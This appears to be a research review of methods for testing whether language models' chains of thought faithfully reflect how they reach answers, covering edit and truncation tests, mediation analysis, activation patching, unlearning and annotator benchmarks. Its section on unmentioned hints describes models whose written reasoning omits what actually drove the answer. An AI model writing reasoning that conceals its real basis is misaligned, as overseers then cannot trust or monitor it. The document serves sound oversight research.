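A tester can compare models with the same average accuracy instead of matching individual questions, but how much this equalises them depends on how the tester measures accuracy. In *Fragile Thoughts*, Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026) gave 13 models the opening steps of solutions to school maths problems and had them finish the solutions. When the opening steps were correct, Gemma 3 4B got 95% of the problems right and GPT-5.2 got 99%. When one equation in those steps had a wrong result, Gemma's accuracy fell to 39% and GPT-5.2's only to 92%. The correct steps had probably left Gemma much less of each problem to solve, so both models scored over 90% despite a large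 difference in ability.

A tester could also adjust the difficulty of each model's problems so that all the models score about 70%. But the models would then be doing different tasks. If a small model adds two numbers and a large one adds sixteen, their reasoning chains will differ in length and in how many later steps an error can affect.

### Checkpoints with equal loss

In a 2023 forum discussion of the work by Lanham and colleagues, a commenter pointed out that their comparison of model sizes also compared models of different accuracy. Another proposed comparing models of different sizes at the same loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A large model reaches a given loss earlier in training than a small one, so the tester would compare an early checkpoint (a copy saved during training) of the large model with a late checkpoint of the small one. Any remaining difference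 in faithfulness would then be due to size rather than performance.

One respondent asked why an equal-loss comparison would matter, since people who worry about scale mostly care about the best performance a developer can realistically achieve. That is a fair point for anyone deciding whether to trust a particular model. The comparison would help explain why faithfulness changes with scale, but it wouldn't make a fully trained model's reasoning any more reliable.

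It is also uncertain whether equal loss means equal capability. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports that models with the same pre-training loss performed alike on 12 tasks, regardless of their size. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) supports this for models trained on the same data, but finds that the relationship between loss and performance changes when the data does. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), however, reports that larger models did better at the same loss. Their advantage was 6.9%, 4.5% and 2.0% on three artificial datasets, measured by training a simple classifier on each model's internal representations. Equal loss is probably a reasonable first approximation within one family of models, but it doesn't guarantee that two checkpoints are equally good at a particular reasoning task.

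Early checkpoints may also be too weak to test. Xin tried eight published checkpoints of OLMo 2 to see how dependence on a CoT changes with the amount of training. On the task Xin used, the best checkpoint wrote correct steps up to the point of the edit in only 20% of cases, and most did so in less than 4%, which left too few usable chains to compare.

Dhoot and colleagues had more success comparing four stages in the training of OLMo-3 on 100 questions that all four versions could usually answer. The model followed a planted wrong answer 19% of the time after supervised fine-tuning, 15% after further training on comparisons between better and worse responses, and 10% after the final stage of reinforcement learning. Model size and the questions stayed the same, so neither can explain the fall. But later versions may have been more confident in their answers, which would make them less likely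 to switch to the planted one.

### A task that requires written steps

Xin instead chose a task on which most problems were too long for any of the models to solve without a CoT. Four boxes contain the letters A to D, and the model has to track them through 2 to 24 swaps, writing out the full arrangement after each one. There are 24 possible final arrangements, so guessing succeeds 4.2% of the time. Without a CoT, the 12 most capable models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families averaged 4.1% on problems with four or more swaps. Models could sometimes solve only the two-swap problems without a CoT, and Qwen3-14B got 58% of those right.

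Xin then replaced the arrangement at one step of the model's chain with a wrong but valid one, removed the later steps and let the model continue.

| Step | Correct chain | Edited chain |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A B C D | A B C D |
| Swap boxes 1 and 2 | B A C D | B A C D |
| Swap boxes 2 and 3 | B C A D | D C A B (inserted) |
| Swap boxes 3 and 4 | B C D A | D C B A |

A model that builds on the inserted arrangement will answer D C B A, and one that recovers will answer B C D A. The two answers always differ because swaps are reversible, which means that different arrangements at one step lead to different final arrangements. A run counts toward the follows-edit rate only if both its continuation and its answer follow from the inserted arrangement.

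Xin ran this test on 25 models with up to 14 billion parameters, using 1,800 problems for each. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Steps correct up to the edit (%) | Correct answer after 24 unedited swaps (%) | Followed the edit (%) | Followed the edit, where own steps were correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 23 | 3 | 18 | 44 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, before post-training | 53 | 3 | 38 | 58 |
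| Qwen3-1.7B | 93 | 45 | 85 | 86 |
| Qwen3-4B | 96 | 85 | 91 | 91 |
| Qwen3-8B | 89 | 69 | 94 | 94 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.6 | 99.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85 | 42 | 73 | 76 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 94 | 30 | 85 | 88 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.8 | 98 | 98 | 98 |

In Qwen3, the follows-edit rate rose from 16–18% in the smallest models to 97–100% in the largest, with both ranges covering versions before and after post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant). Lanham and colleagues found the opposite trend among their larger models. Across all 25 models, the follows-edit rate correlated at 0.99 with the share of chains that were correct up to the edit. Xin concluded that capability is the main driver and saw the result as a sharper version of the link with accuracy that Bentham and colleagues had reported.

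The correlation makes models of similar capability look more alike than they are. Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote correct steps at similar rates (89% and 85%), but Qwen3-8B followed the edit 94% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 73%. A correlation can be very high despite gaps of this size when the models range from almost complete failure to almost complete success.

### What the direction of a change adds

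If a question has only two options, every flip is to the answer the edit implies, so the follows-edit rate adds no information beyond the flip rate. With four options and evenly spread guesses, a third of chance flips will be to the implied answer. In the box-swap task, a random choice among the 23 other final arrangements would match the implied one about 4% of the time, and the intermediate steps would have to match too.

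Indecision raises a flip rate but lowers a follows-edit rate, because a model that loses track will almost never reach the implied arrangement by chance. So a high follows-edit rate is strong evidence that the model used the inserted step, while a low rate could mean that the model ignored the step or got lost.

In Xin's breakdown of the outcomes, the small models mostly neither followed the edit nor returned to the correct chain. Qwen3-0.6B, before post-training, followed the edit in 16% of runs, returned to the correct chain in only 4%, and ended on some other arrangement in 77%. Llama 3.2 3B gave no readable answer in 54% of its runs. No model returned to the correct chain in more than 6% of runs. The small models' low scores are therefore not evidence that they had worked out the answer independently of their steps.

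Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, scored direction in a different task. Their models looked up a chain of facts about invented names in two to six steps, such as finding the r of X and then a fact about the result. They replaced the name at one step with another from the list, so that the edit implied a particular final answer. They used only runs in which the model's original final answer was correct and in the required format. Qwen3-4B switched to the implied answer 88.2% of the time and Qwen3-1.7B 67.6%. The larger model again followed the edit more often, although both models belong to a family that Xin tested.

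### Does a correct prefix remove the difference in capability?

Xin anticipated the objection that a model can't follow an edit if it can't track the boxes, so the last column of the table covers only problems on which the model's steps were correct up to the edit. Among the 12 most capable models, the follows-edit rate still rose with size (rank correlation 0.80). Xin took this to mean that small models rely less on their written steps than large ones do, even when those steps are correct.

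That goes further than the evidence allows, because the filter doesn't check whether a model can correctly carry out the steps after the edit, which it must do to reach the implied answer. Suppose two models always build on the last arrangement they see, but one carries out 97% of swaps correctly and the other 99.9%. If 12 swaps remain after the edit, the first model will reach the implied answer about 69% of the time and the second about 99%, although they depend on the inserted step equally.

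Errors after the edit could explain most of the remaining trend. When Qwen3-4B's earlier steps were correct, it followed the edit 8 points less often than Qwen3-14B, but it also made far more mistakes on long problems even without an edit. The two versions of Qwen3-1.7B differ in the same way despite being the same size. The one that tracked the boxes better followed the edit 28 points more often.

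A better control would have each model continue from the correct arrangement at the same step. If a model finishes 92% of those chains correctly and follows the edit in 91% of the altered ones, its answer depends almost completely on the written arrangement. If it finishes 92% correctly but follows the edit in only 60%, something else is influencing the answer. The runs of Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane need a similar control, since a model that found the right facts on the original path may fail on the new path that the edited name requires.

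The study has other limits. Tracking boxes is an artificial task with a rigid format, and Xin used only one kind of edit and switched off Qwen3's extended reasoning. The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the strongest current models, which may be able to track more swaps without writing out the steps. Xin worked alone but released the data and code, and the whole experiment ran on one graphics card with 16 GB of memory, so other researchers could repeat it cheaply.

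### Why larger models resist errors in ordinary maths

Aravindan and Kejriwal found that larger models withstood errors better. Ministral 3B lost 58 points of accuracy when a school maths solution contained a wrong result, while most of the large models lost between 3 and 8 points, and two lost none. In one problem, GPT-4o-mini used the wrong sum 42 + 14 = 54 and finished with 27 buttons instead of 28. Gemini 3 Flash, given a solution containing 40 − 7 = 89, called this a typo and used 33.

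These results conflict less with Xin's than they seem to. Both studies tested the same versions of Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B. Gemma followed 85% of the box edits and lost 56 points in maths, while Llama followed 73% and lost 35 points. Models of these sizes were therefore easily misled in both tasks. The models that resisted the maths errors were mostly much larger than any that Xin tested.

Xin's explanation is that the errors differ. A false sum contradicts numbers that are still in the question, so a capable model can recalculate it. An inserted arrangement looks like any other, so Xin argued that the model could recover only by silently redoing every swap from the start. But if the earlier steps are correct and still visible, the model only needs to apply two swaps to the last correct arrangement, the one with the false result and the next one. Qwen3-14B could do two swaps without written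 steps on 58% of problems, yet it almost never recovered.

Qwen3-14B followed the edit even on two-swap problems that it could have solved without any written steps. Two-swap problems made up a sixth of the test. If the model had ignored the edit on each one it could solve unaided, it would have followed the edit on about 90% of all problems at most, but it did so on 99.6%. So a model may follow its written steps even when it doesn't need them.

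The format may be part of the reason. Xin's prompt showed three worked examples in which each step continued from the one before, with no checking or corrections, whereas the models in the maths study could explain their answers freely. A model that can recognise a bad step may also still fail to recover from it. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports that larger models were better at identifying irrelevant thoughts, but when researchers inserted short ones into the models' own reasoning, the smallest model performed 1.3 times as well as the largest. Repeating the box-swap test with examples that include a corrected mistake would show how many edits larger models follow only because the format discourages corrections.

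## Does causal mediation analysis solve the problem?

A change to a question can affect a model's answer in two ways. The model may write different reasoning and follow it to a different answer, or it may respond to the new question directly, regardless of the written reasoning. Causal mediation analysis estimates how much of the effect comes from each. Medical researchers use it to learn why a treatment works. *Causal mediation analysis* (Fernainy, Godard-Sebillotte and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example in which diabetes patients with a regular source of primary care have a 14.4% lower risk of complications. Of this, 8.1 points come from getting appointments sooner and 6.3 from everything else. Getting appointments sooner is the mediator, the intermediate step through which part of the effect passes. In a study of CoT, the mediator is the written reasoning.

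### Four combinations of question and reasoning

Suppose a tester changes the Huhulian question so that 20% of the people own a television instead of 30%. The calculation in the reasoning for the changed question is 24% × 20% = 4.8%. The tester then pairs each question with each piece of reasoning and records the probability that the model answers "7.2%", the original answer.

| | Original reasoning | Changed reasoning |
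|---|---|---|
| Original question | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Changed question | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Each effect is a difference from the 0.9 in the first cell:

- The total effect comes from changing both: 0.3 − 0.9 = −0.6.
- The natural indirect effect comes from changing only the reasoning: 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4.
- The natural direct effect comes from changing only the question: 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1.

The direct and indirect effects add up to −0.5, which leaves −0.1 for interaction. As *Causal Mediation Analysis in the Presence of Post-treatment Confounding Variables* explains, the two effects add up to the total if there is no interaction, or if the tester measures them from suitably different starting points. Here, changing the reasoning lowers the probability by 0.4 under the original question and by 0.5 under the changed one, so the reasoning accounts for either 67% or 83% of the total effect, depending on which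 question the tester uses.

Most of this interaction comes from measuring the effects on the probability scale. In log-odds, the indirect effect is −2.20, the direct effect is −0.81 and the total effect is −3.04, which leaves an interaction of only −0.04.

Interaction can also be real. Suppose a model works out 7.2% internally, also reads it in the reasoning, and gives that answer if either source supports it. The four probabilities might then be 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1. The direct and indirect effects are both zero, but the total effect is −0.8. A tester who changed only the reasoning would call the reasoning decorative, which is a reason to report all four probabilities.

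### The first use on chains of thought

Paul, West and colleagues (2024) were the first to study CoT faithfulness this way, in *Making Reasoning Matter*, using twelve models that are now old. They had GPT-4 alter each question, for example changing "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?" to "Is Poseidon similar to the god Neptune?", and filtered the altered questions by hand. They measured each effect as a fall in accuracy, so their positive numbers correspond to negative ones in the example above.

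| Task | Model | Accuracy (%) | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | ChatGPT | 69.2 | 15.3 | 9.1 |
| | GPT-4 | 93.5 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | ChatGPT | 70.1 | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| | GPT-4 | 81.1 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | ChatGPT | 58.8 | 21.1 | 27.4 |
| | GPT-4 | 72.5 | 29.1 | 48 |

GPT-4's indirect effect in maths was low because of the familiar problem of recovery. When Paul and colleagues gave it altered steps, it often treated them as wrong and continued with correct ones. Mediation analysis, like a flip rate, registers this as a weak effect of the reasoning on the answer.

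A model's accuracy also limits the size of the effects, because accuracy can't fall below zero. On the causal task, GPT-4's indirect effect is 8 points larger than ChatGPT's, but as a share of accuracy the two are close (40% and 36%). In LLaMA-3-70B, the indirect effect fell from 67 points on maths problems with two reasoning steps to 38 points with six and zero with seven. Paul and colleagues concluded that longer reasoning is less faithful, but the accuracy limit may explain the drop, because models usually get fewer long problems right.

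For models under 20 billion parameters, they used reasoning written by GPT-4 and called the results "controlled" effects. In medicine, a controlled direct effect instead means the effect when the mediator is held at one chosen value. They tested ChatGPT with both its own reasoning and GPT-4's. Its indirect effect on StrategyQA was 15.3 points with its own reasoning and 2.6 with GPT-4's. On the causal task the figures were 21.1 and 4.6, but in maths they were almost equal. A small model's result therefore partly reflects how it responds to another model's writing, and comparing it with GPT-4's natural effects would be unfair.

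### Hints that act through silent reasoning

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applies mediation analysis to hints that the chain of thought (CoT) never mentions. The tester adds a hint, such as a Stanford professor's opinion that the answer is (B), and collects one CoT with the hint and one without it. The tester then puts the hinted CoT after the unhinted question to measure the hint's indirect effect on the probability of (B), and the unhinted CoT after the hinted question to measure its direct effect.

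When the hint was the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was clearly nonzero in all three small models on all three datasets. The reasoning carried part of the hint's influence without mentioning the hint. The direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect when metadata in the prompt stated the answer outright, and generally smaller when black squares marked the answers in both the worked examples and the question. The paper's explanation is that a model can copy a stated answer and justify it afterwards, but uses a subtler cue while reasoning. In Qwen3-32B, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect, meaning that the reasoning written with the hint made the hinted answer less likely once the hint was removed.

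The language model that judged whether CoTs named the hint caught only 31% of those that did, and only 36% of the CoTs it flagged actually named the hint. Together with its 80% agreement with human annotators, these figures imply that about 13% of the CoTs it judged not to name the hint actually did. That is probably too few to produce the indirect effects alone.

Chance flips, which also distort tests of what an explanation mentions, are a bigger problem here than the judge. Suppose Model Y answers 7.2% without a hint, then sees a hint for 24% and switches to 24% by chance. Its second CoT takes 24% as the share of all Huhulians. If a tester puts that CoT after the unhinted question, the model will answer 24% again, so the indirect effect is large even though the hint had no effect. The paper counts a hint as unnamed only in runs where the model switched to the hinted answer, and selecting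 those runs for the mediation analysis would include such cases. As a control, a tester could add a remark with no hint in it, pick a target option at random, and select and analyse the switches to that option in the same way.

Macar and colleagues came closer to ruling this out. They asked a 14-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 each question 100 times with a professor's hint towards a wrong answer and 100 times without it. They kept the 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they chose a CoT that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They cut this CoT off after each sentence in turn, added each truncated version to the question without the hint, and sampled 100 continuations of each. The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually along the CoT instead of jumping at one sentence.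 They concluded that a hint nudges many small decisions, such as which fact to recall.

A CoT that moved towards the wrong answer by chance would also make that answer more likely as it went on. There is no comparison with CoTs that reached the same wrong answer without a hint. The stronger evidence is that the word "Wait", which often signals a change of mind, appeared 30% less often across all the hinted CoTs.

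### Where text breaks the assumptions

Fernainy and colleagues explain that researchers in a medical study must account for anything that affects both the mediator and the outcome. A tester who puts both the question and the reasoning into the prompt has less reason to worry about such hidden causes, but the text itself creates a problem.

Two of the four combinations pair a question with reasoning about a different question. For example, Paul and colleagues asked about Poseidon and Vulcan, but the swapped reasoning explained that Poseidon and Neptune have similar roles. A model that still answers no may have read the reasoning carefully and noticed that it is about Neptune instead of Vulcan.

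A tester can measure the effect of the mismatch by using reasoning for a different question with the same answer. For example, if 20% of Huhulians owned a television and 36% of those owners had four sets, the answer would still be 7.2%. Suppose placing reasoning based on these numbers after the original question lowers the probability of the answer 7.2% from 0.9 to 0.7. Then the mismatch could account for up to half of the indirect effect of −0.4.

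Swapping the reasoning also changes its length, wording and confidence, and usually the final answer it states. The model may copy that answer, which would make the indirect effect large even if the model used none of the steps.

### Errors as an instrument

*FACT-E* (Sun, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) uses perturbations to correct for bias in a model that judges whether each part of a CoT follows from the part before. Models tend to approve of their own writing, and this tendency is a hidden cause that can affect both the reasoning and the judgement. Statisticians sometimes account for a hidden cause by using an instrument, a source of variation that changes the cause under study but is unrelated to the hidden one. *FACT-E* treats randomly injected errors as an instrument.

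They split a CoT, have the model write another continuation containing an error, and ask which continuation follows better from the first part. In one right-triangle example, the original continuation finds a hypotenuse of 10 and then a missing side of √51. The continuation with the error confuses the two and gives the missing side as 10. Since the model wrote both in the same style, a preference for its own style should not favour either.

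The score is the share of comparisons that the original wins, so it measures how coherent the steps look to the judge. A perfectly coherent CoT could still have no effect on the answer. Sun and colleagues also define the effect as a difference between two ratings, which would be zero for a judge that can't tell the versions apart, but they estimate it by counting wins. Such a judge would pick the original about half the time, for a score of about 0.5. Finally, an instrument should affect the outcome only through the cause under study, but in their causal diagram the errors act on the judging process as well as on the text.

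### Two models with the same mediation

Mediation analysis separates the effect that passes through the reasoning from the question's direct effect, but it doesn't make an indecisive model comparable with a decisive one. Suppose two models differ only in how strongly they favor their original answers. In both, changing the reasoning lowers the log-odds of the original answer by 2, changing the question lowers them by 1, and changing both lowers them by 3. The reasoning then carries two thirds of the effect in both models.

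| | Margin of 1 | Margin of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Original question and reasoning | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Only the reasoning changed | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Only the question changed | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Both changed | 0.12 | 0.73 |
| Indirect effect | −0.46 | −0.10 |
| Direct effect | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Total effect | −0.61 | −0.25 |
| Indirect effect as a share of the total | 76% | 40% |

The indirect effect is more than four times as large in the indecisive model, because equal shifts in log-odds move probabilities near 0.5 the most. Dividing by the total effect would remove this difference if the shifts were small, but these shifts are too large. The indirect effect's share of the total is correct for both models, at 67%, only when the effects are measured in log-odds.

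Mediation analysis handles chance changes in answers better than a flip rate does, because its effects are signed averages. Chance changes from right to wrong cancel those from wrong to right, as long as the tester hasn't selected questions by their outcome. A change of wording may still push answers in one direction. To check, a tester can repeat the analysis with a paraphrased question and the reasoning that the model writes for it. Both effects should then be close to zero.

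### Shares of almost nothing

Comparing models by the proportion mediated, which is the indirect effect divided by the total effect, can be misleading. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* warns that this proportion can be negative or greater than one, and that it can be large even when the effects are too small to matter.

The proportion mediated is also unstable when the total effect is near zero. *Estimand Alignment and Implementation Sensitivity in Causal Mediation Analysis of Environmental Mixtures* reports a total effect of −0.0019 on one liver measure and an indirect effect of −0.0033. Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect gives 174%, but the study's estimate of the proportion, which averages over the uncertainty in both effects, was 38%, with a 95% interval from −66% to 77%.

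Very confident models are likely to have this problem because few edits change their probabilities much. It is also likely when the direct and indirect effects oppose each other, as in Qwen3-32B with the metadata hint. If a hint raises an answer's probability by 0.06 directly and lowers it by 0.05 through the reasoning, the total effect is 0.01 and the proportion mediated is −500%. Reporting the direct and indirect effects separately, with their uncertainty, avoids this problem.

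### Patching the model's activations

Some researchers intervene inside the model instead of swapping text. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, run a model with and without a CoT, then copy activations from the second run into the first at the positions of the reasoning tokens, one layer at a time. They measure how far the log-probability of the answer drops, and compare this with the drop from patching the same number of other tokens:

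score = (reasoning drop − control drop) / (reasoning drop + control drop)

Negative scores count as zero. The score is also zero whenever the two drops together fall below a threshold, because tiny drops would make the ratio unstable. But the score then can't distinguish an effect too small to measure from no effect. A model so confident that no patch affects its answer will therefore seem to bypass its reasoning.

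On StrategyQA, Qwen3-4B scored exactly zero and Qwen3-8B averaged 0.001, while DialoGPT-large, a much older conversational model, averaged 0.014. Each model was tested on only 20 questions, and the Qwen3-8B figure comes from a single layer on a single question. Two other models have identical entries in every column, which looks like an error. Sathyanarayanan and colleagues caution that a low score at a late layer doesn't prove a bypass, since the model may already have moved information from the reasoning tokens to other positions.

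### Unlearning a reasoning step

Editing a CoT leaves the model's knowledge intact, so the model can often restore what the tester removed. In *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) target the knowledge instead. They briefly train the model to make the content words of one step less likely, then ask the question again without a CoT. If unlearning at least one step changes the answer, they count the CoT as faithful.

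The model writes no reasoning before this answer, so the test can't show that the answer depends on the text. It checks whether the text states knowledge that the model uses anyway, which is closer to explanatory faithfulness. Tutek and colleagues therefore used only questions that the model answered the same way with and without a CoT. Comparing those two answers would count the CoT as unfaithful on every one of these questions.

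In 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, unlearning a step changed the answer to more questions than inserting a mistake did. For LLaMA-3 8B on ARC Challenge, unlearning changed 40% of answers and inserting a mistake changed 16%. Each altered model also answered 20 other questions from the same dataset as a check for side effects, and on average 95% or more of those answers stayed the same.

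That is less reassuring than it seems, because unlearning many steps gives the answer many chances to flip, as trying many insertions does in the counterfactual test. If each step has a 3% chance of flipping the answer and the attempts are independent, a ten-step CoT has a 26% chance of at least one flip.

Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*, measured the side effects of unlearning with two controls. Across four datasets, unlearning the real steps changed 36.3% of LLaMA-3 8B's answers. Unlearning irrelevant sentences of similar length changed 22.1%, and unlearning the real steps with their words shuffled changed 24.7%. With side effects this large, the rate that Tutek and colleagues reported isn't a lower bound on faithfulness. They had called it one because unlearning can fail and a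 model can have another route to the same answer.

Scores for both controls also rose with the number of steps, which explains much of the apparent faithfulness of longer CoTs. Side effects also accounted for much of the 3-billion-parameter model's high score. In the 70-billion-parameter model, unlearning the real steps changed only a few more answers than the controls did. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest this is because larger models have more alternative routes to an answer. But they used the learning rate chosen for the 8-billion-parameter model, so the unlearning may have worked less well. As with text edits, subtracting a control does not remove the effect of the margin.

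### Removing shared concepts

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, ask whether a model uses the same concepts when it answers directly as when it answers after a CoT. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They treat each feature as a concept and find those active at the answer position in both runs. They then remove these features from the direct run and measure how much the probability of the answer falls. Like Tutek and colleagues, they use only questions on which the two answers agree.

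Removing the shared concepts lowered the probability substantially, while removing the same number of randomly chosen unshared ones had almost no effect, even when the changes to the activations were equally large. Removing the most active features, shared or not, had only slightly more effect than removing the shared ones. The shared concepts therefore matter to the direct answer, but a model may need many of the same concepts whenever it answers a given question, whether or not its CoT describes how it reaches the answer. Some of the important shared concepts did not appear in the CoT.

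The amount of overlap poorly predicted the size of its effect. High overlap made a large effect only 8% more likely. The effect also depended heavily on the layer, differing by up to 0.3 between neighbouring layers in Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of layer can change how models compare.

Confidence can distort this test in the opposite direction from a flip test. Suppose removing the shared concepts leaves two models guessing among four options, so each gives its original answer a probability of 0.25. That probability falls by 0.70 if it started at 0.95 but by only 0.35 if it started at 0.60, although both models lost everything that supported their answer. Wang and colleagues found larger falls in larger models and took this as greater faithfulness. When they divided each fall by the fall from removing all the features active in the direct run, Qwen3-8B scored 0.96 on LogiQA and Qwen3-1.7B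 scored 0.90.

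## Do the tests agree with independent evidence of faithfulness?

A control edit or a matched set of questions can make a test's scores fairer, but it can't show that the scores track faithfulness. If a corrected truncation test ranks Model X above Model Y, a tester still needs chains whose faithfulness they know from another source to find out whether Model X's reasoning is more faithful.

Such chains are scarce because nobody can directly observe how a model reached its answer. Wang and colleagues, who removed shared concepts from models' activations, wrote that no gold metric for CoT faithfulness exists without a ground truth for the model's underlying reasoning. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) takes the same view and measures only how far existing metrics agree. But metrics can agree because they share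 a fault. If small margins raise both the truncation score and the mistake score, the two tests will agree on which models are faithful even though both may be wrong.

Researchers have tried three other sources of evidence.

| Source | How a chain gets its label | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | Experts read the chain and judge it | They can't see what the model computed |
| Edited models | Researchers give a model a false fact, so they know which of two explanations fits it | The edit may not take hold |
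| Revealing tasks | The answer shows what the model must have used | They cover only influences that researchers can plant |

Most of the results below are AUROCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. A metric that scores below 0.5 tends to rank unfaithful chains above faithful ones.

### What the annotators saw

For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues had two experts in language model reasoning label over 1,000 chains of thought from four models, on questions about logic, algebra, biomedicine and common misconceptions. The annotators were to ignore whether the answer was correct and look for two kinds of unfaithfulness: reasoning built to justify an answer already chosen, and reasoning with gaps, contradictions or irrelevant steps. The most common sign of unfaithfulness was a skipped step, at 24%.

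The annotators had only the text to go on, which is close to what Jacovi and Goldberg warned against. When the text skips a step, the model may still have worked it out internally. In one published example, the model was asked what "coma" originally stood for. It wrote that the word comes from the Greek for deep sleep, concluded that it never stood for a phrase, and chose the correct option. The annotators marked this unfaithful, saying it overturned earlier reasoning without explanation, but the steps they cited follow from the ones before.

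Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.81 and 0.97, where 1 is perfect. But this was the agreement after the annotators had discussed their disagreements and discarded the cases they couldn't resolve, so it is weak evidence of how often two people working separately would agree.

Shen and colleagues then tested eleven detection methods, including several perturbation tests, against the labels. They mainly reported F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged chains that are unfaithful with the share of unfaithful chains that the method flags. Averaged over the 16 combinations of model and dataset, inserting mistakes scored 45 out of 100, early answering 41, paraphrasing 40 and removing steps 36. Random guessing scored 32, and the better of two methods that use a language model to judge the chain scored 62.

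The perturbation tests may beat random guessing on F1 because they are biased towards calling chains unfaithful. Most of them give that verdict whenever the answer stays the same after the perturbation, and a confident model's answer nearly always does. A test that called every chain unfaithful would have an F1 of roughly 41 to 50, depending on which version of the labels is used, without distinguishing faithful chains from unfaithful ones.

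### Wrong answers predict the labels

AUROC avoids this problem because it depends only on how a metric ranks the chains. In *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026) used AUROC to audit the same benchmark. Of 1,303 labelled chains, 340 were unfaithful, and 233 of those (69%) led to a wrong answer. The annotators marked 45% of the chains with wrong answers as unfaithful, and 14% of the chains with right answers.

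A metric can therefore score well just by detecting wrong answers. Angdembay and colleagues used the answer key to measure how well a wrong answer alone predicts the labels. This gave an AUROC of 0.696, and no purpose-built metric did better. They then evaluated the metrics separately on chains with right answers and chains with wrong answers, so that a metric could not gain by detecting wrong answers.

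| Signal | All chains | Wrong answers only | Right answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is wrong | 0.696 | – | – |
| Step removal, as intended | 0.349 | 0.470 | 0.333 |
| Instability between steps, as intended | 0.374 | 0.519 | 0.341 |
| Number of unsupported steps | 0.569 | 0.541 | 0.626 |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.547 | 0.622 |
| Language model as judge | 0.782 | 0.679 | 0.830 |

The judge's figures cover all the labelled chains. The other figures cover 633 chains from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the two models for which the benchmark stores the necessary probabilities.

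On wrong answers, no metric did detectably better than chance. Small effects are still possible, because the 95% interval for step removal, with its scores reversed, runs from 0.462 to 0.598. On right answers, counting the steps in a chain worked about as well as checking whether earlier steps supported each step, so the support check may mostly measure chain length.

### Why the step-removal score is upside down

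The step-removal score deletes each of a chain's T steps in turn and averages the change in the probability of the original answer:

score = (1/T) × Σ |P(answer, whole chain) − P(answer, chain without step i)|

Chains that the annotators called unfaithful scored 0.139 higher on average, although a high score is supposed to mean faithful reasoning. This reversal appeared in both models but was much stronger in one (AUROC 0.29) than in the other (0.43).

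Angdembay and colleagues think the score measures how tightly the answer is tied to the text. If a model can solve the Huhulian problem unaided, it can redo the multiplication after a tester deletes it and still answer 7.2%, so the chain gets a low score. A model that settled on an answer for some other reason, and wrote steps to justify it, can't recover the answer once a step is gone, so its chain gets a high score.

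If that is right, part of the conflict comes from two meanings of faithfulness. The score measures dependence, while the annotators judged whether the text looked like an honest account of the reasoning. A chain that accurately describes a calculation the model could do without writing it out should get a low score but a favorable label from the annotators. The inversion is then good evidence against using the score to predict the annotators' labels, but weaker evidence against using it to measure dependence.

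The average scores fit this account only partly.

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.230 | 0.405 |
| Wrong answer | 0.371 | 0.397 |

Honest mistakes score almost as high as rationalisations, so a high score isn't specific to rationalisation. The low score for faithful chains with right answers stands out, but differences in indecision could explain it just as well as faithfulness. The models were probably surest on these questions, and the score uses probabilities, which barely move when an answer is nearly certain. The absolute value in the formula makes this worse, because random shifts up and down both raise the score instead of cancelling.

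Angdembay and colleagues found the same inversion in a second set of chains that needed no annotators. They took problems that a model first got wrong and then got right after a hint, without mentioning the hint, and compared them with problems it had solved at once. The AUROCs were 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. But this selection also favours problems on which the model wavers. When Llama retried its supposedly hint-dependent problems without the hint, it failed twice in a row on only a quarter of them. They also acknowledged that the model could already solve the comparison problems, so deletions should affect it less there. They therefore treated the result as support for their account of the score, not as fully independent evidence that the score is inversely related to faithfulness.

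Measuring the effect of deletions in log-odds would help separate the two explanations. If models recover because they can redo the missing step, deletions should shift the log-odds less for faithful chains with right answers. If the shifts are about the same size for all four kinds of chain, the difference in scores comes from the margins.

### Is the judge better, or just similar to the annotators?

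The judge, GPT-4o-mini, was the only method that beat wrongness. It received the question, the options and the chain, but not the correct answer. Its scores still predicted whether an answer was wrong, with an AUROC of 0.684, so part of its success may come from detecting wrong answers. That can't explain its results when correct and wrong answers are analyzed separately. On wrong answers, its AUROC of 0.679 partly reflects differences between the models, since each model's separate figure was between 0.60 and 0.66.

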